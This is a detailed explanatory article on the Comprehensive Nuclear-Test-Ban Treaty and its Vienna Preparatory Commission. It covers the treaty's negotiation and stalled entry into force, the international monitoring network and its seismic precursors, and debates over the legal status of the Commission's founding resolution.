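# The CTBTO Preparatory Commission: running a treaty body before its treaty is in force, and what that implies for AI

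## The test-ban treaty and the commission that works without it

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, military or civilian, anywhere in the world. The United Nations General Assembly adopted it in September 1996. By late 2026, 188 states had signed it and 179 had ratified it, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not done so. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (the Commission), based in Vienna, nevertheless does much of the treaty's work. The signatories created it in November 1996 to prepare for the treaty's entry into force. It has since built most of a worldwide monitoring network, which it runs with about 325 staff and a budget of about $139 million a year.

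### What the treaty bans

In Article I of the treaty, reproduced in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026), each party promises not to carry out a nuclear weapon test explosion or "any other nuclear explosion", to prevent such explosions anywhere under its control, and not to encourage or help anyone else to carry one out. The words "any other" cover so-called peaceful explosions, which engineers once proposed for digging canals and harbours. Under Article VIII, a review conference held ten years after entry into force may agree by consensus to permit peaceful explosions underground, but only through an amendment that rules out any military benefit.

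The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but the nuclear powers continued testing underground. The CTBT also bans underground tests.

The treaty sets no minimum size for a banned explosion. Daryl Kimball, the director of a Washington research and advocacy group, said in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States all read the ban as covering any test that produces a self-sustaining fission chain reaction. Subcritical experiments, which stop short of such a reaction, remain lawful, as do computer simulations. A state with a mature arsenal can therefore still study its weapons and, to some extent, improve them. Several governments resented this. Egypt complained during the negotiations that the text was "only another partial test-ban treaty", but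 signed it anyway.

### How the General Assembly came to adopt it

Diplomats began negotiating the treaty in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a standing forum that had 61 member states by mid-1996. The Conference decides by consensus, so any one member can block a text. In December 1995 the UN General Assembly asked for a treaty that states could sign by September 1996.

Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, who chaired the negotiating committee, tabled a complete draft on 28 May 1996 and a revision a month later. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1996) contains his account of the last round of talks. He had looked for ways to meet the remaining complaints, but "every solution seemed to create a new problem", because nearly every concession to one government upset another. He changed only one sentence, so that an inspection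 request would need 30 votes on the future 51-member executive council instead of a bare majority, and told delegations that this was the best outcome they could reach.

India rejected the treaty. Its older complaint was that the treaty did nothing to make the nuclear powers disarm. The United Nations' *Disagreement Remains on Key Issues in Nuclear Test-Ban Talks* (1996) reports that India's representative, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on 20 June that the technological preferences of the nuclear-weapon states had shaped the text more than the needs of disarmament had. India could not accept any limit on its own capability while other countries kept their weapons.

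The other complaint was about the clause that made India's ratification a condition of the treaty's taking effect. India's ambassador to the United Nations, Prakash Shah, called this "implied coercion". He explained to reporters at the United Nations' *India Press Conference* (1996) that every country has a right to decide whether to sign a treaty, and this one could not become a treaty without India. Ramaker had already answered that the clause left each state free to stay out and placed no obligation on a state that did. He was surely right about the law, since a rule about when other states become bound does not bind India. But Shah was also describing pressure, and the clause guaranteed that India would face a good deal of it.

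The United Nations' *Draft Test Ban Treaty Before Disarmament Conference Best That Could Be Achieved* (1996) records that on 20 August India told the Conference it would not let the text go to the General Assembly in any form. Australia then bypassed the Conference and submitted the treaty as a draft resolution to the Assembly, where no single state has a veto. The Assembly adopted it on 10 September by 158 votes to 3 (Bhutan, India and Libya), with 5 abstentions. The treaty opened for signature in New York on 24 September, and 71 states signed that day.

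The detour saved the text but left its entry-into-force clause unchanged. A majority could adopt the treaty over India's objection, but under that clause India and 43 other states could each prevent it from entering into force.

### Signature, ratification and entry into force

Adopting a treaty settles its wording but does not commit any state to it, as the roll call in the UN General Assembly's *Comprehensive nuclear-test-ban treaty* (1996) shows. Of the nine states now keeping the CTBT from entering into force, seven voted for it: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. India voted against it, and North Korea did not vote.

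After the treaty's adoption, a government can sign it to declare that it supports the text and intends to consider joining. Signing does not yet bind the state to the ban. The state must also ratify the treaty, which means formally consenting to be bound, through its own constitutional procedure. In the United States, for instance, the president needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. The state then deposits a document with the Secretary-General of the United Nations.

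Most treaties enter into force once enough states have ratified them. The CTBT enters into force 180 days after the last of 44 named states ratifies. Until then, it does not bind even the states that have ratified it. Fiji, the first to ratify, has been waiting since 10 October 1996.

Signing a treaty still has some legal effect before the treaty enters into force. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The duty lasts until the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. A state that has ratified has the same duty before entry into force, provided that entry into force is not unduly delayed.

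This obligation is much narrower than those in the treaty itself. It forbids a state to do anything that would make the treaty pointless, and a nuclear test explosion is the obvious candidate. It does not require states to admit inspectors. The Convention does not specify when a delay becomes undue, though thirty years is a long time, or what a state must do to show that it no longer intends to join. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 but kept its signature, and the Arms Control Association says Russia is therefore still obliged not to act against the treaty's object or purpose.

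Governments that support the treaty recognize that this duty does not replace entry into force. A draft General Assembly resolution of October 2025, reprinted in the NPT Briefing Book, urges all states to maintain their moratoriums on testing and to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It adds that these measures lack the "permanent and legally binding effect" of entry into force.

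India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed the treaty, so they do not owe even the limited duty that comes with signing. They are also the only states that have openly tested since it opened for signature. This does not show that signing alone kept other states from testing, because the states that most wanted to test had the most reason not to sign.

### The 44 states of Annex 2

Annex 2 lists the states that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. It includes every state that was a member of the Conference on Disarmament on 18 June 1996, took part formally in that year's session, and appeared in the International Atomic Energy Agency's tables of countries with nuclear power reactors or research reactors. These criteria cover countries with some nuclear technology, including many that had no interest in weapons. A cut-off before 17 June would have left out Israel and North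 Korea, which were among the 23 new members the Conference admitted that day and are two of the nine listed states whose ratification is still missing.

Some delegations had wanted the treaty to take effect after a set number of ratifications, whichever states they came from. In June 1996 Antonio de Icaza of Mexico, who moderated the talks on the entry-into-force clause, relayed a warning from non-governmental organizations that a single state could hold up the treaty for reasons unrelated to testing. Two months later Mexico called the clause the treaty's "most serious shortcoming" and pointed out that states which had ratified would have no means of bringing the ban into force among themselves.

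Six of the nine missing states signed the treaty within three weeks of its opening day: China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, among others, counts eight missing states and mentions Russia separately because it once ratified the treaty.

The treaty's parties cannot shorten the Annex 2 list of states that must ratify, because Article VII allows amendments only after entry into force. Article XIV does provide for a conference at which the ratifying states look for ways to speed up entry into force. They have met every second year since 1999. They decide by consensus and can urge a government to ratify, but they cannot waive the requirement that it do so. At the September 2025 meeting they regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the Annex 2 states.

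States outside Annex 2 have kept joining the treaty. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 187 signatories. Tonga is the 188th, and its ratification on 7 July 2026 brought the number of ratifying states to 179, according to the CTBTO's *Tonga ratifies CTBT, completing Treaty universalisation in Pacific region* (2026). None of the recent additions brings entry into force closer, because the last Annex 2 state to ratify was Indonesia, in February 2012. Russia's withdrawal of its ratification has since reduced the number of Annex 2 ratifications from 36 of 44 to 35.

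### The Commission and what it runs

Every state that has signed the treaty is a member of the Commission, whether or not it has ratified it, so the United States, China and Russia have seats, while India, Pakistan and North Korea do not. As the CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission* sets out, the signatories founded it by a resolution of 19 November 1996, which also gave it standing as an international organization in its own right, outside the United Nations. Its two main duties are to promote signature and ratification, and to build a verification system that will work from the first day the treaty is in force. One working group prepares its decisions on budgets and administration, and another prepares those on verification. Many people, and the Commission's own website, use "CTBTO" for the body that exists today, but strictly the CTBTO is the permanent organization that will be created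 when the treaty enters into force. Only states that have ratified the treaty will belong to it.

The Commission's staff form the Provisional Technical Secretariat (the Secretariat), which opened in Vienna on 17 March 1997 and is headed by Executive Secretary Robert Floyd. At the end of 2025 the Secretariat had 325 staff on fixed-term appointments, about two thirds of whom worked on verification. The Commission's budget was about $139 million for 2025 and stayed the same for 2026. Part of the budget is in dollars and part in euros, and the total counts one euro as one dollar, so the real cost in dollars depends on the exchange rate. Most of the money comes from the signatories, which each pay a share based on the United Nations scale of assessments.

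The International Monitoring System (the monitoring network) is the largest thing the Commission has built. The treaty provides for 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. Seismic stations, which measure waves in the ground, account for 170 of the stations. Another 60 are infrasound stations, which pick up sound in the air too low for people to hear, and 11 are hydroacoustic stations, which pick up sound in the oceans. These three technologies can locate an explosion but may leave doubt about whether it was nuclear. The other 80 stations sample the air for radioactive particles, and about half of them are also meant to detect radioactive gases that can seep out of an underground test. By the end of 2025 the Commission had certified that 293 stations met the technical specifications, and it had also certified 14 of the laboratories.

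The stations send their data to the International Data Centre in Vienna, a division of the Secretariat with about a hundred staff. The data centre processes and analyses the measurements, then sends the raw data and its findings to the signatories, many of which have national centres to study them. This is provisional operation, which means running the system before the treaty is in force. On-site inspections, in which an international team searches the area of a suspicious event, can take place only after entry into force. Kimball argues that without inspections, the network may be unable to establish whether a very small seismic event was a nuclear explosion, a chemical explosion or an earthquake.

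### Timeline, 1976–2026

- 1976: The forerunner of the Conference on Disarmament sets up a group of scientific experts to study how states could detect nuclear tests together by sharing seismic data. The group is still at work twenty years later, when the United Nations' *Conference on Disarmament Concludes 1996 Session* (1996) credits it with helping the treaty negotiations.
- January 1994: Negotiations on the treaty begin in Geneva.
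- 10 September 1996: The General Assembly adopts the treaty, which opens for signature two weeks later.
- 19 November 1996: The signatories create the Commission.
- 17 March 1997: The Secretariat starts work in Vienna.
- 1998: India and Pakistan each carry out a short series of nuclear tests.
- 1999: The United States Senate votes against ratification, 51 to 48. The ratifying states hold their first conference on speeding up entry into force.
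- 2000: Russia ratifies.
- 2006–2017: North Korea carries out six nuclear tests. The monitoring network detects all of them, as the Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) notes.
- February 2012: Indonesia ratifies.
- November 2023: Russia withdraws its ratification.
- 30 October 2025: President Donald Trump announces that the United States will resume nuclear testing. He accuses Russia and China of testing in secret, which both deny, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).
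- Early 2026: The United States alleges that China set off a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. The network's data on the event are inconclusive.
- 7 July 2026: Tonga ratifies.

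## Doing the technical groundwork before negotiations

When diplomats began negotiating the treaty in January 1994, they could build on existing work on how to verify it. A committee of seismologists, the Group of Scientific Experts, had been meeting in Geneva since 1976 to design a worldwide network for detecting underground explosions, and it was preparing its third global trial. Underground tests had always been the hardest to verify. Explosions in the air or the sea produce sound waves that travel a long way, and those in the air also spread radioactive debris. An explosion buried deep enough may produce only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

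### The 1958 experts and the quarrel over inspections

An earlier group of experts, from Canada, France, the United Kingdom, the United States, Czechoslovakia, Poland, Romania and the Soviet Union, had met in Geneva on 1 July 1958 to study how states could detect violations of a test ban. They had very little data, because the first fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada, had taken place less than a year earlier. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected the test no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, the agency changed the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska that showed many other signals of similar size on the same day.

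The experts estimated that a network of about 180 "control posts" would correctly identify 90% of earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, but only a small share of those equal to one kiloton. Inspectors would have to investigate the remaining 10% of the larger events. The Soviet side estimated that there would be 20 of these unidentified events a year, and the American side estimated 100.

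Governments then bargained over the number of inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union offered three at most. Soviet leaders thought inspectors would be spies, while the Kennedy administration doubted that the Senate would accept a treaty with fewer inspections. That summer the two countries and the United Kingdom gave up on banning underground tests and signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which had no verification system.

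Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, attribute the omission of underground tests to science that could not yet support satisfactory verification. All three worked at NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research institute built with American money to record Soviet tests. The science was certainly weak, but the disagreement over whether to allow three inspections or seven was not about seismology. Nobody built the control posts, but Console cites a later comparison with other networks suggesting that they would have detected events down to magnitude 3 rather than magnitude 4.

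### A standing group with a narrow task

Experts went on meeting in Geneva from time to time. After one meeting in July 1973, two young researchers at the Swedish Defence Research Establishment, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, concluded that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a permanent group with a clear mandate from the governments that would one day negotiate a treaty. Sweden proposed this to the Conference on Disarmament, then under an earlier name, in the spring of 1976. The Conference set up the group on 22 July that year.

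The Conference asked the group to "specify the characteristics of an international monitoring system", including its stations, communication links and data centres. Dahlman (2013), in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, recalls that the group had to keep to seismology for political reasons. It had no power to negotiate, and it avoided judging whether a test had taken place. Its official title referred to measures "to detect and identify seismic events", but in August 1991, after fifteen years, it told the Conference on Disarmament (1991) that it had not yet addressed the identification of seismic sources.

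The group's narrow task made it easier for reluctant governments to take part. Dahlman, who chaired it from 1983, writes that its work was neither a substitute for negotiations nor a commitment to start them. Even so, Romania was the only Warsaw Pact country with experts at the first session in August 1976, according to Console's list, which also includes experts from the United States, Canada, Japan, India, Egypt and Nigeria. The Soviet Union and its other allies joined within a year, and Chinese experts were attending by 1986.

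The group met for about four weeks a year. Experts wrote papers, alone or with colleagues from other countries, and the scientific secretary, Frode Ringdal, turned them into reports. He held the post for all twenty years, although Norway was only an observer at the Conference. The group sent the Conference a progress report after each session and a longer report at each major stage. Its chairman could also address the ambassadors directly. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Six Hundred and Second Plenary Meeting* (1991) lists him as a speaker alongside national representatives. The group had only two chairmen, Ulf Ericsson of Sweden until his death in 1982 and then Dahlman, whereas international bodies usually rotate the post. Dahlman thinks this continuity, together with a long mandate, kept the work consistent. He also calls the Geneva meetings the tip of an iceberg, because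 hundreds of people at national institutes were building stations and testing what the group proposed.

Its first full report, in March 1978, proposed a network of more than fifty stations, a system for exchanging their data, and international centres to process them. The report divided the data into two levels. Level I briefly described each signal by its arrival time, strength and frequency. Level II was mainly the recorded waveform, which a station would send only on request. This division reflected the technology of the time, when analysts read the measurements off seismograms by eye and sent them by telex at about 80 bits a second.

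### Three global trials

The Group of Scientific Experts ran many small trials and three global Technical Tests (GSETT-1, GSETT-2 and GSETT-3). Most of the signals came from ordinary earthquakes.

| | GSETT-1 | GSETT-2 | GSETT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | October–December 1984 | April–June 1991 | January 1995–early 2000 |
| Countries | 37 | 34 | 60 by the end |
| Stations | 75 | 60 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary by the end |
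| Data exchanged | Level I only | Level I and Level II | Continuous waveforms from primary stations, waveforms on request from auxiliary ones |
| Data centres | Moscow, Stockholm, Arlington (Virginia) | The same three and Canberra | Arlington only |

The 1984 trial used the World Meteorological Organization's telecommunication system, which already linked weather services around the world. The trial gave the group useful experience but exposed equipment problems and a lack of common standards. The next step was to exchange waveforms, so that analysts at the centres could check and refine the stations' readings.

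Until then the Soviet Union and its allies had wanted to move slowly, and for many years their experts had not attended technical workshops outside Geneva. In July 1986, the year after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the Soviet ambassador, Victor Israelyan, suggested that the international centres receive and process waveforms. Ringdal and colleagues remember this as a radical change of atmosphere. The group agreed on a second trial in 1987 and published a revised design in 1989.

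GSETT-2 collected 42 days of data in the spring of 1991. National centres sent about 500 megabytes, a large amount at the time, though today's network handles 36 gigabytes a day. The communication links mostly worked well, and fewer than 2% of the 36,000 messages had format errors. The analysis went less smoothly, according to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament. The four centres worked on the same data, but only about 40% of the events in the final bulletins had been reported by all four. More than half of the detected signals could not be matched to any event. A fifth of the detections arrived after the deadline, and final bulletins generally came out a day or two behind the seven-day schedule, and in a few cases fifteen days or more.

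The network was also uneven, with about half the stations in or around Europe and very few in Africa and South America. The European stations picked up many quarry blasts and rock bursts. Even the larger earthquakes, which should line up along the edges of the tectonic plates, appeared scattered on the map.

For its third trial, the group replaced the four centres with one, which removed the need to reconcile their results. It also divided the stations into two tiers. About 50 primary stations would send data continuously, and about 100 auxiliary stations would supply waveforms on request to help the centre locate events more precisely.

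The centre also needed better software. Older programs started with a guess at an event's location and then searched for a combination of signals that fitted it. Ringdal and Kværna had developed another method at NORSAR in 1989. It covers the area of interest with a grid of points, 2,562 in the global version. For each point, the program continuously adds up the detections that would fit an event there, allowing for the waves' travel time to each station. When a point's total passes a threshold, the program declares an event.

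The United States offered to host the single centre, which had about 50 full-time staff and cost an estimated $30 million a year. By the time it closed, its analysts had listed 99,212 events in their reviewed bulletins. In August 1994 the group had planned a network of 58 primary and 93 auxiliary stations, but the trial ended 15 primary stations short.

All of this depended on voluntary national funding, which could be withdrawn, and the United States paid the largest share. In November 1993, just before negotiations began, Congress decided that the Pentagon's research agency should stop concentrating on seismic arrays, clusters of linked sensors that pick up weak signals, because the technology was mature. The agency later asked Norway to take over three of the arrays and their running costs. NORSAR replaced the lost funding with money from a Norwegian government programme for the far north,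 which dealt mainly with nuclear safety and contamination in north-west Russia.

### From the third trial to the treaty's network

In December 1993 the Conference decided that the treaty's negotiators should take the group's work into account, and three months later the group's members presented the plan for GSETT-3 to the negotiators, who adopted much of it. The treaty provides for a single international data centre and two tiers of seismic stations, 50 primary and 120 auxiliary. Most of the primary stations were already taking part in the trial. The group proposed the auxiliary network, and the negotiators changed it only slightly.

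They also kept the earlier practice of not passing judgement on events. The data centre can filter out events that look natural by objective criteria, but each state decides whether any that remain were nuclear tests. Each state therefore needs its own experts, and Ringdal and colleagues worry that developing countries may not have them.

The group held its 45th and last session in August 1996, but its trial, GSETT-3, continued. From 1997 the Commission, carrying out its founding resolution, made the trial part of its own work. The centre in Arlington issued bulletins for three more years while the Secretariat built up its own centre in Vienna. The United States then donated the software, and the last releases reached Vienna in early 2002. Some people moved too, including Bernt Hokland, NORSAR's chief seismic analyst, who spent eight months at the Arlington centre in 1995 and later seven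 years as a lead analyst in Vienna.

The treaty's other monitoring technologies had no similar history of joint trials. Few countries knew much about detecting explosions through radioactive particles, underwater sound or infrasound, and they had shared little of what they knew. A team of experts under Peter Marshall of the United Kingdom, formed in late 1994, had to begin by explaining to the delegations what each method could do. Even so, the negotiators agreed on 151 stations of these kinds in under two years. Evidently a technology could be included in the treaty without two decades of joint trials, but these were included at an earlier stage of development. Dahlman describes infrasound and the detection of radioactive gases as still in their infancy when governments negotiated the treaty.

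A dedicated satellite system was left out because of its cost. Politics also affected the list of stations. Earlier drafts had named four stations in India, but after the negotiators rejected its proposals, India refused to have any on its territory listed. In the final text, those four entries read "to be determined".

On-site inspections were the hardest issue, as they had been in 1963. Participants at a January 2018 meeting, summarized in *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* (2018), recalled that scientists could discuss monitoring tools fairly freely even when the diplomats were stuck. They could not discuss inspections as freely, because an inspection means letting foreigners search a state's territory.

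### Whether the group kept the test ban alive

*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017), published by VERTIC, a London organization that works on treaty verification, argues that the group helped to "keep the notion of a comprehensive test ban alive" when governments had little or no interest in one. It also claims that the group was the only continuing multilateral dialogue on disarmament during the Cold War. The second claim is wrong, since the same Conference negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention between 1980 and 1992. Governments were also sometimes interested in a test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom held unsuccessful talks on a comprehensive ban from 1977 to 1980.

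The timing is also evidence against the larger claim. The group had a workable design in 1978 and a much better one in 1989, but neither led to negotiations, which came after the Cold War had ended. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in October 1990, and the United States and the United Kingdom had moratoriums by 1992. The Conference decided to negotiate in August 1993, and agreement on a mandate followed later that year. The group's own progress had also depended on politics. It could hardly have tested the exchange of waveforms on that scale without the Soviet change of course in 1986. VERTIC describes the group's scientific progress as unconnected to political negotiations, but that may be true only of formal negotiations.

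Taking part in the technical work did not commit states to ratifying the treaty. At least seven of the nine states whose ratification is still missing sent experts to the group at some point: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan, the Soviet Union (now Russia) and the United States. India attended the first session.

Technical work sometimes removed a political obstacle. In the 1980s many in Washington suspected that the Soviet Union was breaking a 1974 agreement that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Their yield estimates relied on the first seismic waves to arrive, which travel unusually well through the old, stable rock beneath the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. NORSAR's scientists measured a different type of wave and found that estimates based on the first waves alone were too high for explosions in the southern part of the site. In 1988 each superpower measured an explosion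 at the other's test site, and the dispute over yields faded. This work took place outside the group but involved some of the same people.

The group did make the treaty quicker to negotiate and its network quicker to build. Negotiators finished the text in 31 months, whereas the chemical weapons treaty had taken twelve years, and the Commission inherited a running system and people who knew how to operate it. Participants at the 2018 meeting thought the scientific work had brought the treaty about sooner. That seems right for the period after 1993, when governments wanted a treaty and the design was ready. There is much less reason to think the group made governments want one. Console, Dahlman and at least two of the three NORSAR historians served on the group, so their accounts may favor it.

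### The proposed group on nuclear disarmament verification

Several of the group's admirers have wanted a similar effort for nuclear disarmament, where the task would be to verify that states have dismantled their warheads. Dahlman proposed an open network of scientists in 2013, because governments were not negotiating the subject in any forum. VERTIC preferred an official group on the Geneva model. In April 2017 it consulted 33 researchers, diplomats and officials from eleven countries at workshops in Vienna and Pretoria. The participants thought the mandate should come from the UN General Assembly, so that every state would have a stake in the group whether or not it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In October, VERTIC presented the results of its regional consultations at a seminar at UN Headquarters in New York (VERTIC, 2017).

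Seismology is only a partial comparison. Seismic waves cross borders, so other states can record them without permission, and a state can share its earthquake recordings without revealing how its bombs work. But inspectors who watch a warhead being dismantled come close to some of a government's most secret information. VERTIC acknowledged that the new group would have to cover a much wider range of materials, equipment and facilities, some of them highly sensitive.

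Participants at the 2018 meeting also disagreed about how useful technical work could be without negotiations. Some argued that governments need to know what they can verify before they settle a treaty's text. Others replied that technical work can go only so far alone, and the summary in *Verification in multilateral nuclear disarmament* concedes that the political hurdles arguably need more attention. The Biological Weapons Convention offered a warning. Its member states tried to negotiate a verification system in an ad hoc group, but they gave the group so broad a mandate that the talks became overloaded and produced none.

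Two temporary groups of government experts at the United Nations have studied the subject. The first reported in May 2019, in *Group of Governmental Experts to consider the role of verification* (2019). The General Assembly then asked a second group to look specifically at the idea of a standing scientific body. The group's 25 members included experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States, India and Pakistan, and they made decisions by consensus. They discussed the merits, drawbacks and possible mandate of such a body. The summary of their unanimous May 2023 report, *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023), recognizes the work already done on the idea and recommends that states continue to discuss verification, but it does not recommend creating the body.

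Two years later the idea had made little further progress. The July 2025 newsletter that opens with VERTIC's *A tale of two anniversaries and the future of biological weapons control* (2025) also has an article about asking UN member states whether they want the group.

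## Writing the founding document: legal status and mandate

By the summer of 1996 the negotiators had a design for a monitoring network and a working trial of its seismic part, but no organization to build the rest. Under Article II of the CTBTO's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022), the states parties establish the permanent organization and its three organs: a conference of all parties, an executive council and a technical secretariat. A treaty has no parties until it enters into force, so the permanent organization could not exist before then. Yet Article IV requires the verification system to be ready to do its job on the day the treaty enters into force, and nobody could build 321 stations in the 180 days between the last ratification and that date.

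The signatories therefore needed a second document that would take effect at once. On 19 November 1996, in New York, they adopted the CTBT States Signatories' *Resolution Establishing the Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization* (1996). The resolution is very short, and its substance is in an annex of 22 numbered paragraphs, followed by an appendix of verification tasks. Wolfgang Hoffmann, a German ambassador who later became the Secretariat's first head, had prepared the text in Geneva while the treaty was still under negotiation. Many of the delegates there had also drafted the 1993 resolution that set up a preparatory commission for the chemical weapons treaty, and they reused most of its format, although that earlier commission had no worldwide network to build.

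### What the signatories told the Commission to do

Under paragraph 1, the Commission's purposes are to make "the necessary preparations for the effective implementation" of the treaty and to prepare the first conference of states parties. The later paragraphs list tasks, but most of the lists begin with "inter alia", and the appendix is only illustrative. The Commission can therefore take on work the drafters did not name, as long as it serves those purposes.

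Paragraph 4 makes signature the only condition of membership, which is why Russia kept its seat after withdrawing its ratification. The resolution has no procedure for leaving. Paragraph 2 required the UN Secretary-General to convene the first session within 60 days of the fiftieth signature. Since 71 states signed on the opening day, the deadline was 23 November, and the Commission met on 20 November.

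Only nationals of signatory states may work for the Secretariat. The staff came to apply the same restriction to purchasing and told bidders that goods and services must come from signatory states, although the resolution contains no such rule. In 2012 the procurement office asked whether a supplier could provide round-the-clock software support partly through an office in a country that had not signed. The Commission's lawyers replied, in an opinion printed by the United Nations (2013), that the rule could support either answer. They recommended allowing it if that office did only a minor part of the work and had no physical access to the Commission's computers.

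Paragraph 13 obliges the Commission to ensure that the verification system can operate at entry into force, and to report to the first conference on the system's readiness. Since nobody knows when the treaty will enter into force, the system has to be more or less ready all the time.

Under paragraph 14, the Commission is to supervise the development and testing of the monitoring network and the data centre and, "pending their formal commissioning, provisional operation as necessary". The drafters did not specify what the operation must be necessary for. On a narrow reading, the Commission may run a station only long enough to prove that it works. On a broad reading, it may run the whole network continuously, because faults appear only in regular use. The Commission has followed the broad reading, though its lawyers still describe the network as operating "in test mode". A government that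 wanted to cut costs could appeal to the narrow reading, which the text also permits.

Paragraph 15 deals with on-site inspections. The Commission drafts the inspection manual, proposes a list of equipment, trains inspectors, and buys and tests their instruments. It has done this partly through large field exercises.

Paragraph 18 gives the Commission a modest role in ratification. It is to "follow the ratification process" and give signatories legal and technical advice if they ask for it. The Commission has no instruction there to campaign or to approach states that have not signed, yet the CTBTO treats promoting the treaty as a main duty.

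The Commission also decided in 2006, after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, that it could send monitoring data to tsunami warning centres. In 2011, after the Fukushima nuclear accident, it began sharing data with other international organizations. Its lawyers cite these decisions as examples of implied powers, which an organization may use even though its founding document does not list them. A power to help with tsunami warnings is hard to derive from the task of preparing for a test ban, so the better justification may be that the members agreed to it.

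Paragraphs 5 and 6 cover costs and voting. Paragraph 20 transfers the Commission's assets, debts and functions to the permanent organization at the first conference of states parties, and paragraph 21 dissolves the Commission when that conference closes.

### Whether a resolution can create a legal person

An organization needs legal personality to own equipment, hire staff and make contracts in its own name. Paragraph 7 gives the Commission "standing as an international organization", authority to enter into agreements, and whatever other legal capacity its work requires.

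The signatories could grant this before the treaty was in force because states can make a binding agreement in almost any form. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". On this view, the resolution is a separate agreement with its own starting date. The Secretariat takes this position in the CTBTO's *National Implementation Measures* (2012), stating that the resolution took effect on adoption and that states signing the treaty later were automatically bound by the resolution.

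Some states have held that the resolution binds them only politically, so their authorities need not recognize the Commission as a legal entity. They take this view because the resolution has no signatures, ratification clause or procedure for settling disputes, and because nobody registered it with the United Nations, as the UN Charter requires for treaties. The legal scholar Masahiko Asada also treated it as a political document in a 2002 article. He reported that at least one delegation had objected to the word "shall" during drafting because it thought the text was meant to be political. Other delegations disagreed, and the word stayed in. Anthony Aust, a former legal counsellor at the British Foreign Office, however, classed the resolution as a supplementary treaty to the CTBT.

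In a second opinion in the same United Nations volume, the Commission's lawyers argued that the resolution was binding. They noted that it uses "shall" almost throughout and takes away the vote of any member that does not pay. They also cited a 1994 judgment in which the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by Bahrain and Qatar were a binding agreement, because they listed commitments that both sides had accepted. Bahrain's foreign minister had said that he meant to sign only a record of a political understanding. Finally, the lawyers argued that states had treated the resolution as binding in practice. Members had been paying about 90% of their contributions each year, and none had protested at being listed as in arrears. The United Kingdom had printed the resolution in its official treaty series, and even the governments that called it political had sent accredited representatives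 to Vienna.

The argument from wording is the strongest. The Bahrain case helps, though ministers had signed the text in that case and nobody signed the resolution. Practice proves less than the lawyers suggest, since a government may pay its share and attend meetings because it supports the project, not because it feels legally bound. The lawyers also argued that a signatory must comply with the resolution to avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, since the treaty is meant to be verifiable. That argument relies heavily on a narrow duty. The lawyers were also assessing the legal standing of their own employer.

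It is clearer that the Commission is a legal person than that each paragraph of the resolution binds each member. Some lawyers believe that an organization has legal personality only if its founders grant it expressly, which paragraph 7 does. Others think it follows from having organs that can make their own decisions, or from the functions that states have assigned. The Commission meets all three tests. Bauer and O'Reilly, two members of its staff writing in a personal capacity in 2016, describe it as a separate international organization from the one the treaty will create. What an individual government owes the Commission is less certain. The failure to register the resolution matters here too, because under the UN Charter a state cannot rely on an unregistered agreement before a UN organ, including the International Court of Justice.

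John Carlson, who used to run Australia's nuclear safeguards office, says only that it "could be argued" that a signatory that takes part in the Commission acquires obligations limiting its right to renounce the treaty (*Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, 2019). If he is right, a state that joined the Commission simply by signing the treaty may have committed itself to more than it expected.

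### Agreements with Austria and the United Nations

Paragraph 22 requires only "the Host Country", Austria, to give the Commission and its staff the legal status, privileges and immunities they need. Austria's headquarters agreement with the Commission, in force since 1 November 1997, recognizes the Commission as a legal person, protects its premises, and gives privileges to its officials and to national delegations. Through European tax law, the agreement also exempts the Commission from value added tax throughout the European Union.

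The United Nations and the Commission signed a relationship agreement on 26 May 2000, which entered into force a month later. According to the CTBTO (2004), no preparatory commission had made such an agreement with the United Nations before. It is based on the agreement between the United Nations and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The United Nations and the Commission exchange information and attend each other's meetings, and the Commission's officials may use UN travel documents.

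### What happens at a station without an agreement

Under the treaty, states own the monitoring stations they host and are responsible for running them, but the Secretariat has authority over the network. Because responsibility is divided, the Commission and the host state sign a facility agreement that sets out in detail how they will build, upgrade, run and maintain the stations. In the agreement, the state also exempts the Commission from taxes and customs duties and grants it the immunities it needs for the work.

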